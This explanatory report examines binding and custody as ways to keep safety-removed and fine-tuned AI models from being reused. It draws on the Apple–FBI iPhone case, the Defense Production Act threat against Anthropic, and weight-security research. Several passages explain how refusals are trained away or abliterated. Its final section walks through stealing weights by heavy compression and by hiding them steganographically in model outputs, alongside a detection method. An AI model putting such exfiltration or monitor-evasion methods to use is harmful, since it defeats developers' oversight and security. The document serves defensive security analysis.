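# Preventing the reuse of safety-removed and fine-tuned AI models through hardware binding and custody

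## What is a safety-removed or fine-tuned model, and how can it be reused?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a large file of numbers and a program that computes with them. The companies that build these models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and usually run separate filters alongside them. Some users have good reason to want a version with part of that protection removed, or with its behaviour altered for a particular job. Safety testers need a model that will answer dangerous questions so that they can measure its knowledge. Intelligence agencies want one that will process classified documents without refusing, and security firms want one that will break into software so that they can fix the flaws it finds.

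A version made for one of these purposes can generally be used for other purposes and by other people. Developers have two broad ways to prevent this. One is binding, which is any measure meant to make a model run only on particular hardware or in a particular deployment. The developer can then hand over the file and hope that it is useless anywhere else. The other is custody, which is possession of the model's file, with the power to decide who may run, change, copy or delete it. A developer that relies on custody keeps the file and lets other people send requests to the model.

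### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are numbers produced by training and stored in a file. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, because an ordinary weights file contains no check on who runs it or where.

A model's file size is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 405 billion weights, needs at least 810 GB of memory at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. The paper estimates that running a model takes around 20% more memory than the model itself occupies, so the 70-billion-weight model needs about 168 GB, or three Nvidia H100 processors with 80 GB each. At the paper's price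 of roughly $25,000 per processor, that comes to $75,000 before servers and electricity, though many users would rent instead. A connection of one gigabit per second transfers the 140 GB file in about 19 minutes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It can adjust every weight, and the result is then a second file as large as the original. Cheaper methods leave the original weights alone and train a small file of extra ones, an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the adapter holds a correction for some of the large matrices (grids of weights) inside the model. Where the base model would use a matrix W, the adapted model uses

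W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Suppose that W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million weights, and that the rank, the width of the thin matrices, is 16. B then has 8,192 × 16 weights and A has 16 × 8,192, which makes 262,144 together. An adapter that corrects two such matrices in each of 80 layers has 160 × 262,144 weights, or about 42 million. At 2 bytes each that is 84 MB, roughly one part in 1,700 of the 140 GB base model, and the same gigabit line carries it in under a second.

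The adapter is useless without its base model, because BA is only a correction to W. Someone who steals an adapter for an open-weight model can download the missing 140 GB, but an adapter for a closed model, whose developer does not publish the weights, is of little use unless the thief can also get access to the model. Anyone who has both files can add BA to W and save the sum as an ordinary full-size model that runs by itself.

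### Refusals inside the weights, safeguards outside them

Developers use fine-tuning, among other methods, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is part of the weights, so it is copied with the file, but more training can remove it for far less than the original training cost. A safety-removed model, also commonly called "unlocked" or "uncensored", is a version that has had this behavior removed or was never trained to have it.

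External safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitoring that run around a model and are not part of its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such system, meant to block harmful cybersecurity work. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a request, and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the blocked request instead.

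These safeguards all work only while users reach the weights through Anthropic's own software. Someone running a copy on other machines would have no reason to run the probe or the classifier. The copy would still have its trained refusals, but that person could remove them with further training.

### The altered versions of 2025 and 2026

The difference between two versions of a model may have little to do with their weights, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show. Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release and passed risky requests to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, share "identical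 model weights". The arrangement continued in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes.

The two products nonetheless perform very differently on cybersecurity tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently that its performance was almost the same as Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but is sold without the classifiers, had the strongest cyber results of any model the company had released. Mythos is not a safety-removed model, because it keeps its trained refusals, although Anthropic describes it in one passage as having "no safeguards". In testing, it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

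Binding the weights therefore cannot keep Mythos separate from Fable. The two models share the same weights and differ only in accounts and filter settings, so a machine approved to run Fable already holds Mythos's weights. Binding could still hinder a thief trying to steal the shared weights. The thief would not need to find the machines that serve Mythos, because a copy of Fable's weights would be enough.

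Helpful-only models, by contrast, do have different weights. A helpful-only model is a safety-removed version that a developer makes for its own testing. Anthropic produced one during the training of Mythos 5.1. In several tests of biological and chemical knowledge, the ordinary model tended to score too low because it refused, so the company took a number of its reported scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot (a copy of the model saved partway through its development). Panels of experts from inside and outside the company also used that snapshot, with web search and research tools attached. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, so safety removal is a matter of degree.

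Some evidence suggests that such a version would be worth stealing. When Anthropic tested whether its models could run influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared too easy to separate strong models. But a helpful-only snapshot is a separate set of weights with few legitimate users, which makes it a very good candidate for binding. A developer could in principle tie it to the machines used for testing.

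It is less clear whether Claude Gov has its own weights. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced a custom set of models that only agencies working in classified environments may use. The listed improvements include a better grasp of intelligence documents, more proficiency in certain languages and fewer refusals when the material is classified. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* describes the models as specifically trained for this work. That suggests different weights, as do the language gains, which would be hard to get from looser filters alone. However, Anthropic's announcement does not state outright that the weights differ, and some of the reduction in refusals could come from changed instructions to an unchanged model. If the weights do differ, binding could tie them to the classified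 network; otherwise, Claude Gov is in the same position as Mythos.

Anyone outside the companies with the skill and computing power can alter an open-weight model, and many people publish the results. Jinx-32B is a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other publishers offer "abliterated" models, whose makers removed the refusals by editing the weights directly instead of by further training. In each case the weights differ from the original, but hardware binding can't restrict either version because both are already on public servers.

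### Copying, borrowing and repeating

Someone who wants to use an altered model outside its intended purpose can copy the file. This requires access to a place where the weights are stored or used, and it gives the person the most freedom to reuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a locally hosted model is difficult or impossible to monitor, and that its holder can fine-tune it without restriction. The holder can also keep that version permanently, even if the developer later withdraws it.

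A person can borrow access to a running model without having its file. They may use a colleague's account or a stolen API key (the code that identifies a program to the developer's servers), or they may use a legitimate account for a purpose the developer did not approve. The developer keeps more control here than over a copied file. Solaiman and colleagues note that the developer of a hosted model can monitor users, limit how often they send requests and block them at any time, though they also list leaked and stolen keys among the weaknesses of hosting. The number of people with access also matters. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but Help Net Security also reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use it without verification inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.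 Access through such a product is narrower than direct access and presumably harder to misuse.

The remaining route is to repeat the method that made the version. Anyone who knows that a developer produced a helpful-only model by training away its refusals can try the same on an open-weight model, without access to the developer's machines. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also reproduce capabilities. Anthropic says that illicit distillation of Claude takes place at industrial scale and can reproduce its capabilities without the safeguards, according to Help Net Security. The company also claims that its defences in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, though that reduction does not by itself show how much worse the resulting imitation is.

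These routes are alternatives, and a person who finds one of them closed will try the next. A measure is therefore worth only as much as the cheapest route it leaves open:

cost of reuse = min(cost of copying, cost of borrowing, cost of repeating)

Hypothetically, if an outsider could copy a version for $10 million, borrow access to it for $50,000 or repeat the method that produced it for $5,000, the cost of reuse would be $5,000, the cheapest of the three. Hardware that raised the cost of copying to $1 billion would not change that.

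The formula should compare the costs of getting a model good enough for the intended purpose, because the routes can produce models with different capabilities. Removing the refusals from a weak open-weight model gives a weak safety-removed model, which may be enough for someone who wants abusive text but is no use to someone who wants the hacking ability of Mythos. For the most capable closed models, repeating the method may be the most expensive route, at least until an open-weight model catches up.

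### Who might reuse a version

How hard it is to reuse a model also depends on who is doing it. A customer already has access and only needs to use it for another purpose or lend it to someone else. If the customer also has the model file, copying it takes almost no effort. An insider at the developer may be able to reach the weights, including helpful-only snapshots that customers never see. A thief has neither access nor the file, and has to break in, bribe someone or steal a key.

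The host is the party whose machines run the model, and it may be neither the developer nor the customer. Fable 5.2 is available through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On classified networks, Anthropic has worked through Palantir, a software contractor that builds Claude into its clients' systems. Unless the hardware shields the model's weights, the host can access them in ways an ordinary user can't.

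A government can buy or host a model, and it can also try to force the developer to change it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of safeguards. Against a government with such powers, the developer's custody of the model is partly a legal question, because a court or statute might require the developer to make a version it had declined to make.

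Binding mainly addresses copying. It is most relevant where a customer or host has to hold the model file, and it does little to stop someone from using a borrowed account on an approved machine. Custody keeps the file from the customer, but the developer then has to guard it against insiders and thieves, which is expensive. Barkha Mathur reports in the Business Standard article *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and, by Amodei's account, had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A single issue could have been enough for a thief to reach the weights, though probably few of them offered a way to do so.

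## Why could unlocking software be tied to one iPhone, and does that carry over to AI models?

In 2016 Apple and the FBI fought over a similar problem after a court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of one locked iPhone. The order proposed both binding and custody to stop anyone from using that software on other phones. Engineers for both sides then explained in sworn declarations how well they thought this would work.

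Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, had used the iPhone for his job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the FBI had a search warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, Farook's employer, but not the passcode. The passcode had four digits, so there were only 10,000 possibilities. FBI engineer Stacey Perino estimated in *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government's Reply* (2016) that software could try them all in less than a day. However, the phone's operating system, iOS, imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and could make the data permanently unreadable after ten. Copying the encrypted data to a faster computer would not have helped, because the encryption key depended on both the passcode and a number fused into the phone's processor.

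### The order of 16 February

On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable an iPhone's erase function, remove the delays that software added between passcode attempts, and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The order suggested a file that would run from the phone's working memory and leave the installed system and the user's data unchanged. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone.

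Under the order, the work could take place at a government facility or at an Apple facility, where Apple would keep the phone and the FBI would send its guesses from a remote computer. Three days later, the Justice Department emphasised that Apple could keep custody of the software at all times. The identifier was a form of binding, while using Apple's facility was an optional form of custody.

The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to uphold an order making a telephone company help investigators record the numbers dialled from a suspect's line. Both sides used that case to argue over how closely Apple was connected to the crime, how heavy a burden the order would place on it and whether the FBI needed its help.

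### How a signature confines software to one phone

The binding relied on digital signatures. Apple keeps a private key secret, and every iPhone contains the matching public key. Apple uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of software. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that software, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

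Perino had not seen Apple's source code and relied on the company's published security documents and his own tests. He explained that the public key sits in the boot ROM, memory that the manufacturer hardwires into the processor and later software cannot change. The code in this memory runs first when the phone turns on. It checks Apple's signature on the next program before loading it, and that program checks the one after it, until the core of the operating system is running.

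So far this only restricts the phone to Apple's software. Apple restricts the software to one phone during installation, when the phone sends three kinds of information to an Apple server: a digest, or short fingerprint, of each software component; a random number that it uses once, called a nonce; and its ECID, a 64-bit number unique to its processor. The server signs them together:

signature = Sign(private key; software digests, ECID, nonce)

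The phone loads the package only if the signature is valid for those values and the ECID is its own.

If someone copies a package made for phone A onto phone B, phone B will not load it because the ECID is wrong, even though the signature is valid. If they replace A's ECID with B's or edit any of the software, the signature no longer matches the data, so phone B still will not load the package without a new signature, which only Apple can produce. The nonce also stops people from saving an old package and reinstalling it later on the phone it was made for.

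The binding depends on the private key staying with Apple and on the phone's hardware making the check, so it holds even though the ECID is not a secret. As a second safeguard, Perino suggested that the software read the phone's ECID and quit if it was the wrong one. Anyone with the file could delete this second check if the file were unsigned, but because it is signed, deleting the check would stop the file from loading.

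Perino described an earlier failure of the hardware, a flaw in the boot ROM of the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 that let people load unsigned software. The FBI and Cellebrite, a forensics company, both used the flaw to build passcode-guessing tools. Apple fixed it in the iPhone 4S in 2011. Perino knew of no published method that would work on a 5C whose owner had not entered the passcode since turning it on. But Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, argued that published exploits are a poor guide to what security firms and criminals can do, in a declaration that Apple filed with Hanna's *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna in Support of Apple Inc.'s Reply* (2016).

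### Apple's objections and the government's answers

Apple (2016) filed a motion to vacate the order on 25 February, with a first declaration from Neuenschwander attached. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reported that the company insisted the case was not about "one isolated iPhone". The government replied on 10 March in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), calling the order "modest" and pointing out that, by Apple's own estimate, the work might take as few as six of its 100,000 employees as little as two weeks.

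Neuenschwander raised the most important technical objection in his second declaration, on 15 March. He explained that Apple writes one operating system for all phones of a given model, and that each phone gets a personalised signature during installation. He thought that once the unlocking software existed, Apple, "or a malicious actor with sufficient access", could probably adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes.

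Neuenschwander's warning is consistent with Perino's statement because they were describing different software. Perino meant the signed file, which would have been useless on any other phone. Neuenschwander meant the general software that Apple would have before signing it. A thief who took only the general software would still need Apple's signature, or a flaw in the target phone, to run it. The "sufficient access" in Neuenschwander's warning must therefore include access to the signing process. Binding would have prevented the signed file from being used on other phones if it left Apple, but Apple would still have needed secure custody of everything it kept, including the general software and the signing process.

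The software may not have been the hardest part to obtain. Perino noted that public tools already performed similar functions on older iPhones and mainly needed updating and Apple's signature. Neuenschwander replied that using them would save Apple no time, since it would have to audit unfamiliar code, but he accepted that the FBI and its partners could develop code of this type. That makes the signing key the main thing to protect. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) read a government footnote as an implied threat to demand the source code and the signing key if the company kept refusing. With both, the government could have made unlocking software for any iPhone of that model without asking Apple again. Perino cited Apple's guidance to developers that a signing identity is completely compromised once it leaves the physical control of the people authorised to use it.

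Apple's Neuenschwander also warned that criminals might threaten or coerce the engineers who built the software. Deleting the software afterwards would not have removed that risk, because the engineers would still know how to build it.

Deleting the software might not have been possible anyway. Apple's lawyers argued that destroying it would jeopardise criminal cases, according to passages of their motion quoted by emptywheel (2016). Defendants can challenge the reliability of a tool that produced evidence against them, and courts have sometimes ordered the government to disclose such tools. Farook was dead, so this problem would have arisen only if the phone led to someone else's trial. It would have arisen more often if police forces had started using the software in ordinary prosecutions.

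Apple had good reason to expect more requests to unlock phones. The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in later cases, and Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, spoke of thousands of phones. Apple argued that repeated use would make the unlocking software easier to steal and that foreign governments could demand it too.

MacRumors' *U.S. Government Calls Apple's Opposition to iPhone Unlocking Order a 'Diversion'* (2016) reports the government's replies. The government's lawyers saw no reason to think the code would ever leave Apple, which had shown it could protect sensitive code. They also saw no evidence that the order would lead to others, but added that Apple could handle a large volume of requests if it did. This was a reasonable answer to concerns about Apple's workload, but it did little to address the argument that more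 requests would mean more risk.

The objections about theft of the software, misuse of the signing process and coercion of staff concern the file and the means of making another one. Better security could reduce those risks. Other objections concern precedent. Complying could have led to more orders at home and similar demands abroad, and Apple claimed that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech. These objections would have applied even if the software had been perfectly bound to one iPhone. More orders would also increase the risk of theft, because a tool that Apple had to keep ready for thousands of cases would be harder to guard than one it used once.

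### The case ended without a ruling

A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request. The government applied in October 2015 and he ruled on 29 February 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, in his view, the government wanted the court to give it authority that Congress had chosen not to confer. His argument was about the All Writs Act, so tying the software more securely to one iPhone would not have changed it. The court in California did not have to follow his ruling.

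The California court never decided the question. The day before the hearing on 22 March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone (Choi, 2017). A week later the government had the data, which it credited to "the recent assistance of a third party" (Decker, *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker on Government Request*). Judge Pym then withdrew her order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*).

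Apple therefore never had to make the software, and nobody tested the binding. The outsider had found another way to get the phone's data less than three weeks after Perino wrote that he knew of no published jailbreak that would work on the phone. Even perfect control over Apple's software would not have blocked that method.

### Phones and models compared

Binding is unusually easy to enforce on an iPhone because Apple designs the hardware, writes the operating system and holds the signing key. For an AI model, these roles usually belong to different companies. Nvidia may make the chips, Amazon may own the machines and Anthropic may have trained the model. An ordinary AI chip has no public key from the model's developer in its permanent memory, and it runs whatever weights its operator loads without checking where they came from. Engineers could build chips that check for a licence first,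 but the protection would then come from new hardware, not from the model's file.

A developer could still sign a weights file today. The signature would help an honest customer confirm that nobody had tampered with the file, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from running it, because they could skip the check. Adding a machine's identifier to the file has the same weakness, because whoever holds the file usually also controls the program that loads it and can use one that ignores the identifier. Perino's second safeguard, software that quits on the wrong phone, worked only because the phone would not load an edited version, and an ordinary AI server has no such restriction on weights.

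A stolen copy of the signed file for Farook's phone would therefore have been useless without that phone, while a stolen safety-removed model is not tied to one device. Security experts who supported Apple warned that a signed update "not truly limited to a single device" would act as a skeleton key for every phone of its type. The government could answer that its file was limited to one phone, so the warning fits a safety-removed model much better.

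If Apple had deleted all of its unlocking software, it would still have had the engineers, method and signing process needed to rebuild it, possibly in less than the original estimate of about twelve person-weeks. A developer that deletes a safety-removed model likewise keeps the original weights, the training examples and the staff who know what to do, so it can easily make another.

Former employees or outsiders who knew Apple's whole method still could not have run the software on a locked iPhone without either Apple's signature or a new flaw in the phone. Someone who knows how to remove the refusals from an open-weight model faces no such barrier. With a closed model, that person would also need the weights, which the developer controls much as Apple controlled its signature. But each of Apple's signatures worked for only one phone and revealed nothing about the key, so Apple could supply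 one without giving up control over the next. A developer that hands over weights permanently gives up control over their further use.

Custody carries over to AI models more easily. With the phone at Apple's premises, the FBI would have sent passcode guesses to software it never held, roughly as customers send requests to a hosted model. But that software would have done only one thing, for one phone, and would no longer have been needed once the FBI found the passcode. A hosted model answers many kinds of requests for as long as the customer has access, so keeping the model file on the developer's machines would leave more opportunity for misuse than Apple's custody of the unlocking software would have.

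### The threat against Anthropic in 2026

The question of what a government can make a company build came up again in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that he would use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

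The Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. The government regularly uses it to make suppliers fill its orders first. It also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that these broader powers are largely untested.

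Rozenshtein separates two demands that the threat might have covered. In one, the Pentagon would demand the same Claude model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this is an existing product on different terms, since the weights would not change. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein considers this contested, but thinks the Act's broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

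Alternatively, the Pentagon could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks this looks much more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. The Act's regulations let companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could respond that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts might doubt that a few ambiguous words grant such a large power, and Anthropic could also argue, as Apple did, that the order compelled it to express values it rejects.

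The helpful-only models that Anthropic makes for its own tests complicate this distinction. The government could argue that a version without trained refusals already exists, so no retraining is needed. Anthropic could reply that it does not supply that version to anyone, and the regulations depend on what a company supplies. If the government won that argument, the dispute would shift from whether Anthropic must make such a model to who may hold it.

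Rozenshtein treats the iPhone cases as the closest analogy to forced retraining, but the government has a stronger legal basis for compelling retraining. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies to act, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps in powers that courts already have. The technical differences favour Anthropic. The government could defend its 2016 order as modest because Apple could confine the software to a single phone, but it could not promise to confine retrained weights in the same way on ordinary AI hardware.

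Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, report that three days after the ultimatum he carried out threats to end a $200 million contract and designate the company a supply-chain risk, which led to litigation. They write that the government was "invoking" the Act but describe no order under it. Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, describes only a threat. Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026, so the government would need another extension to use these powers after that.

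A future retraining order could still use the 2016 custody arrangement and keep the altered weights on the developer's machines. The FBI could accept remote access because it needed only one passcode. A military that wanted to use the model on a classified network, possibly for years, would have much more reason to insist on its own copy.

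## What can still be reused when the developer keeps the weights?

Most customers don't need their own copy of a model and can send requests to servers that the developer runs or rents. But an outsider, an employee or the company that owns the servers may still be able to take the weights, and anyone with a working account can use the model for another purpose or train a different model on its answers.

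### Fine-tuning on the developer's machines

A customer can order an altered version of a model without receiving a file. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. The developer's servers train on them, store the resulting adapter or full set of weights, and return a name for the new version. When a request from the customer includes that name, the servers load the version and send back its answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

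Under this arrangement, the developer can intervene at every stage. It can reject training examples, test the new version before switching it on, log requests, and apply the same filters as for any other model. If the customer misuses the version, the developer can suspend the account or delete the adapter. It can also retire the base model, which makes every adapter for it useless.

The contract determines what happens to an adapter when the customer leaves. Letting the customer export it poses little risk to the developer if the base model is closed, but if the base is open-weight, the customer can then run the fine-tuned model anywhere. If the developer promises to delete the adapter instead, the customer still has its training examples and can upload them to another service the same day.

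Customers may also use hosted fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list "unfiltered fine-tuning" as a special form of access for safety testers, because training on custom data can bring out harmful behaviour that a model does not otherwise show. If an ordinary customer gets similar data past the developer's checks, the training produces a safety-removed model that the developer never meant to make. But staff can find and delete this model because it is on the developer's servers.

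### How well developers guard the weights

The developer keeps this control only if nobody steals the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop. The table follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

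| Level | What a system at this level can stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (likely) |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks that are opportunistic, untargeted or of moderate effort (likely) |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (likely) |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (likely) |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions (a plausible claim, not a likelihood) |

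SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and for processors that protect the weights while the model runs. SL5 calls for eight layers and a fully isolated network for all weights except those in production. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out more detailed requirements.

SL5's exception for production suits a helpful-only model unusually well. A model that serves millions of customers has to be connected to them, but a developer could keep a version for its own tests on the isolated network. But researchers who want convenient access may make another copy elsewhere, and RAND warns that one less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. Every altered version with its own weights is also one more file to guard.

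Developers seldom claim a RAND level in public. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers, whereas the previous one was meant to stop opportunistic theft. The company described more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights. This is roughly the ambition of SL3, though the two scales are separate. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. She stressed that no public statement confirmed this.

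RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface could ease this disagreement, because most researchers need to run a model but not to read its whole file.

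### Do the cloud hosts count as insiders?

A developer that rents its servers also has to trust their owner. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to work on decrypted weights, and the server's owner may be able to read them then.

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, used this weakness to argue that Anthropic was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal its weights, including corporate espionage teams. Yet Claude ran in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, a competent team with unlimited physical access to the machines could extract the weights without much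 difficulty.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud platforms. He later added that a policy update of 14 May, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, addressed Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope.

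Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed mostly about the word "insider". The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky thought it natural to include people at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He later explained that he had meant only people with that authorisation, and that he believed Anthropic was well protected against data-centre staff who could reach the machines but lacked it.

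Habryka has the better argument about the wording. A reader who sees corporate espionage teams on the list of attackers would be unlikely to guess that the executives of three large technology companies might be exempt. It is harder to judge whether those executives could have taken the weights, because Clinton would not discuss particular partnerships. Karnofsky also doubted that they would want to. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

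On either reading, the standard left out Anthropic's own employees with lasting access to the systems that hold the weights, who are the people best placed to copy a helpful-only snapshot. The policy has since changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the 2026 version as the policy's most significant update yet and explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

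### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are large, a developer can slow a thief who has already broken in by limiting how much data its servers send out. If a server can send out only 1 GB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights from it would take 1,000 days, which gives the developer time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic described limits of this kind as "preliminary". It hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's network.

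The same limit does almost nothing to protect an adapter, because at 1 GB a day, an 84 MB adapter can be copied out in about two hours. This matters most when the base is an open-weight model. Network limits also do not stop an insider who can carry a drive out of the building.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft with little downside for customers, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Two later papers include some numbers relevant to this disagreement.

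*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines a thief who compresses the weights before sending them. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training one from scratch. The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, reducing each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. With that much compression, 1 TB of weights that would otherwise take 1,000 days to send could be sent in 72.

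A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers repaired it with only a twentieth as much training data. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not run full tests on the compressed model, so it may not be much use to a thief.

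Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography:

days = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data sent to each account per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. Suppose the thief controls 200,000 accounts, each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the text can hide data. The thief can then extract 0.6 GB a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size reduces that to 188 days.

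The chance of success changes even more. If the chance of discovery is 0.1% each day, the thief has about a 0.25% chance of going undetected for 6,000 days and an 83% chance of going undetected for 188. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. These assumptions favour the thief, because few groups could run 200,000 accounts unnoticed and the assumed compression goes beyond the level at which even the small model kept nearly all its ability. Still, a limit that looks safe for the full file may be far too loose for a compressed one. The developer could try training its model to resist compression, but when the researchers did this, the weights became only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

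Rinberg and colleagues looked for the hidden data itself. A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the seed can repeat the calculation and check which token the model should have picked. Small differences between computers sometimes change the result legitimately, but a token the real model would almost never have produced suggests that someone altered the answer to carry a message.

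In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, this check left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. The researchers estimate that stealing 1 TB through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false alarm rate of below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so the number of false alarms to investigate could differ a hundredfold.

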